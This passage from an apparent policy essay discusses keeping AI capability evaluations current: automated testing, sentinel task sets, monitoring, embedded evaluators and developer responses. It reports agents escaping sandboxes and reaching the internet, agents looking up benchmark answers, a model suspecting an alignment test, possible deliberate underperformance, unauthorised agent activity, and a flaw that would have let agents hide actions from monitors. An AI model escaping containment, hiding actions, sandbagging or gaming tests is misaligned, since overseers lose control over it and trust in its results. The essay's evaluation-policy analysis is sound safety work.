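Containment can also weaken a test. If a developer cuts off the internet during an assessment, the model loses many of the connectors that customers use, which adds to the shortfall in measured performance. OpenAI's statement about the pause concerns internal use, so outsiders presumably kept their access to its released models and could go on building scaffolds while the company was unable to test.

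### AI systems that run the tests

Automation could shorten the three weeks. Kapoor and colleagues automated much of the work of running their tests and used language models to help read the records from four of them. The records showed agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face and booking flights with the wrong credit card. The same kind of review exposed the scaffold that leaked answers.

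OpenAI's security work in September is evidence that AI agents can also search for attacks. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. In some experiments, agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Human testers do the same kind of open-ended searching in a hacking assessment, and agents can do it in parallel.

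Building a good scaffold is a somewhat different job, but AISI's use of Codex to build an attack scaffold suggests agents can do at least part of it. If automation cut the human time for a test from three weeks to one working day, testing all 120 scaffolds would take 432 evaluator-weeks, or about nine people working for a year, which is a practical team size.

There are two reasons to expect less from automated re-testing. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from 13 hours to 6 only because people read the runs, so an automated test with no human review could be badly wrong. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In an Apollo Research experiment on GPT-5.5 that OpenAI describes, the model learned that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. It still answered correctly, but 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that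 it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. A developer that uses a model to elicit its own abilities, or those of a close relative, would have to rule out deliberate underperformance.

Automation also helps the people who write scaffolds. By February 2026, most new public MCP servers in Stein's data showed signs of AI assistance. If AI makes both testing and building ten times faster, testers will be no better able to keep up.

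### A small set of warning tasks

A developer could save more work by running a full test only when a quick one gives cause for concern. For the quick test, it would keep a small "sentinel" set of tasks and re-run them whenever a strong scaffold appears.

Ndzomga's method for cheaper leaderboards, which keeps only the tasks of medium difficulty, is the nearest worked-out approach to re-testing. The operator finds those tasks by running five to ten agents on the full benchmark. The operator then reruns the full benchmark from time to time and chooses new tasks if the small set's ranking no longer matches the full one well.

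However, his rule for choosing tasks is wrong for a safety sentinel. A task that an agent passes with probability p provides information about its ability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task it passes half the time and about 0.05 for one it passes 5% of the time. Very hard tasks are therefore of little use for ranking agents, because every agent fails them. But a safety assessor cares about those tasks most, since the first success on one may mean that a scaffold has given an agent a new capability.

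A sentinel set for one model should therefore consist mainly of tasks that matter for the threat and that the model failed in the original assessment. Suppose testers run 20 such hacking tasks three times each with every new scaffold. If a scaffold raises the success rate on each task from zero to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 60 runs is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At AISI's average cost, the 60 runs would come to about $600, so testing six models with 120 scaffolds in a year would cost $432,000.

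A success would start a full re-test, but the testers would first need to repeat the runs in the old set-up. If the model's true success rate had been 1% all along, 60 runs would produce at least one success about 45% of the time, even if the new scaffold made no difference.

Shortening the runs to save money would defeat the purpose of re-testing, because models score lower with less time. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, six models ran with time limits from 1/128 of the normal limit up to the full limit, and every model's score rose with every doubling. The last doubling raised Claude Fable 5.2's score from 43.5% to 54.6%, but added only 4 points to GPT-6.1 Sol's. If testers compared an old result from full-length runs with a new one from half-length runs, a scaffold that added 11 points to Fable's score could appear to add nothing.

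The sentinel tasks will themselves go out of date. Ndzomga found that his selection became less reliable over three and a half months as new agents arrived, and expects a sudden jump in capability to do more damage than gradual change. Repeated use also raises the chance that tasks leak into training data. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend tests that refresh monthly, tasks that software generates at the moment of testing, and private sets with strict access controls. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. (Language models did the main drafting of this RAND report, and people directed, checked and revised it.)

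Like a safety margin, a sentinel gives no warning about a tool that its tasks don't involve. Open-world evaluations, in which agents attempt a few long tasks in real settings and people study the runs closely, could uncover the effects of such a tool. They take a lot of human time, and an agent acting on live systems can do harm, so they are better suited to an occasional search for new threats than to routine checks on 120 scaffolds.

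### Choosing scaffolds from real use

Monitoring can show testers which scaffolds to re-test. A developer that hosts its model could notice that many accounts have begun using the same new tool, or that a few are completing much longer attacks than before. It could then rebuild those accounts' set-up and run the sentinel tasks in it.

The review OpenAI began after the Hugging Face incident suggests that ordinary testing can miss a lot. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its own agents. That number doesn't indicate what monitoring customers would find, but it does show that a developer can learn a good deal by reviewing its past records.

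Monitoring also has gaps. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

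### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, which could add people and shorten delays. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

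According to the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's six-person team has desks and company equipment at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require cuts in narrow categories that both agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly.

Six people working full time would provide about 276 evaluator-weeks a year, more than the 216 in the quarterly example. But their job is to review the company's risks as a whole, and nothing suggests that they will spend the year re-testing old models. Clubic also reports that they can't see customer data, so they can't look directly at the scaffolds customers are running and will depend on Anthropic's staff or public projects to learn about new ones.

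OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first assessors. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

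All four projects concern how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models. None aims to measure what a released model can do with new scaffolds built by outsiders, so this phase will do little to keep assessments up to date as such scaffolds appear.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the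 programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Giving these evaluators the right to choose a few released models and new scaffolds each quarter and test them together would be a small change, but the most useful one for dealing with ageing results.

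### What a failed re-test can change

If a re-test finds that a model has reached the threshold with a new scaffold, a developer that hosts the model can respond without the cooperation of the scaffold's author. It can block the kinds of request the scaffold makes, lower usage limits, require proof of identity for sensitive work, or restrict the most dangerous capabilities to approved customers. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

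These measures hurt customers who have built products on the model, and developers will be reluctant to use them. But they can work within days, much faster than changing a scaffold that may exist in thousands of copies.

A developer that has published a model's weights has none of these options for copies people have already downloaded, and can add safeguards only to later models.

Open models also limit how much a developer gains by restricting a hosted one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall, though the gap may be wider or narrower for a particular dangerous ability. But scaffolds move easily between models, as Poetiq showed when it built a puzzle solver on an open model from OpenAI.

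Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January, and an open model of similar ability follows in May. In April, someone publishes a scaffold that would make either model dangerous. The company's next quarterly re-test begins in July, takes three weeks, and leads it to restrict the hosted model at the end of the month. By then, anyone could have been running the scaffold on the open model for more than two months.

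If the company had run sentinel tasks in April, it could have restricted its own model and warned the open model's developer before that developer published the weights. A quick, rough test in April would therefore have been more useful than a thorough one in July, because publishing the weights is the only step that nobody can reverse.

After publication, the remaining defence is to make the targets harder to attack. While looking for security holes in its own systems, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on some affected systems. After OpenAI told them, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions, which protect users who install them against that attack whichever model an attacker has. The maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem,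 but they did not release a new version then, so users remained exposed for months.
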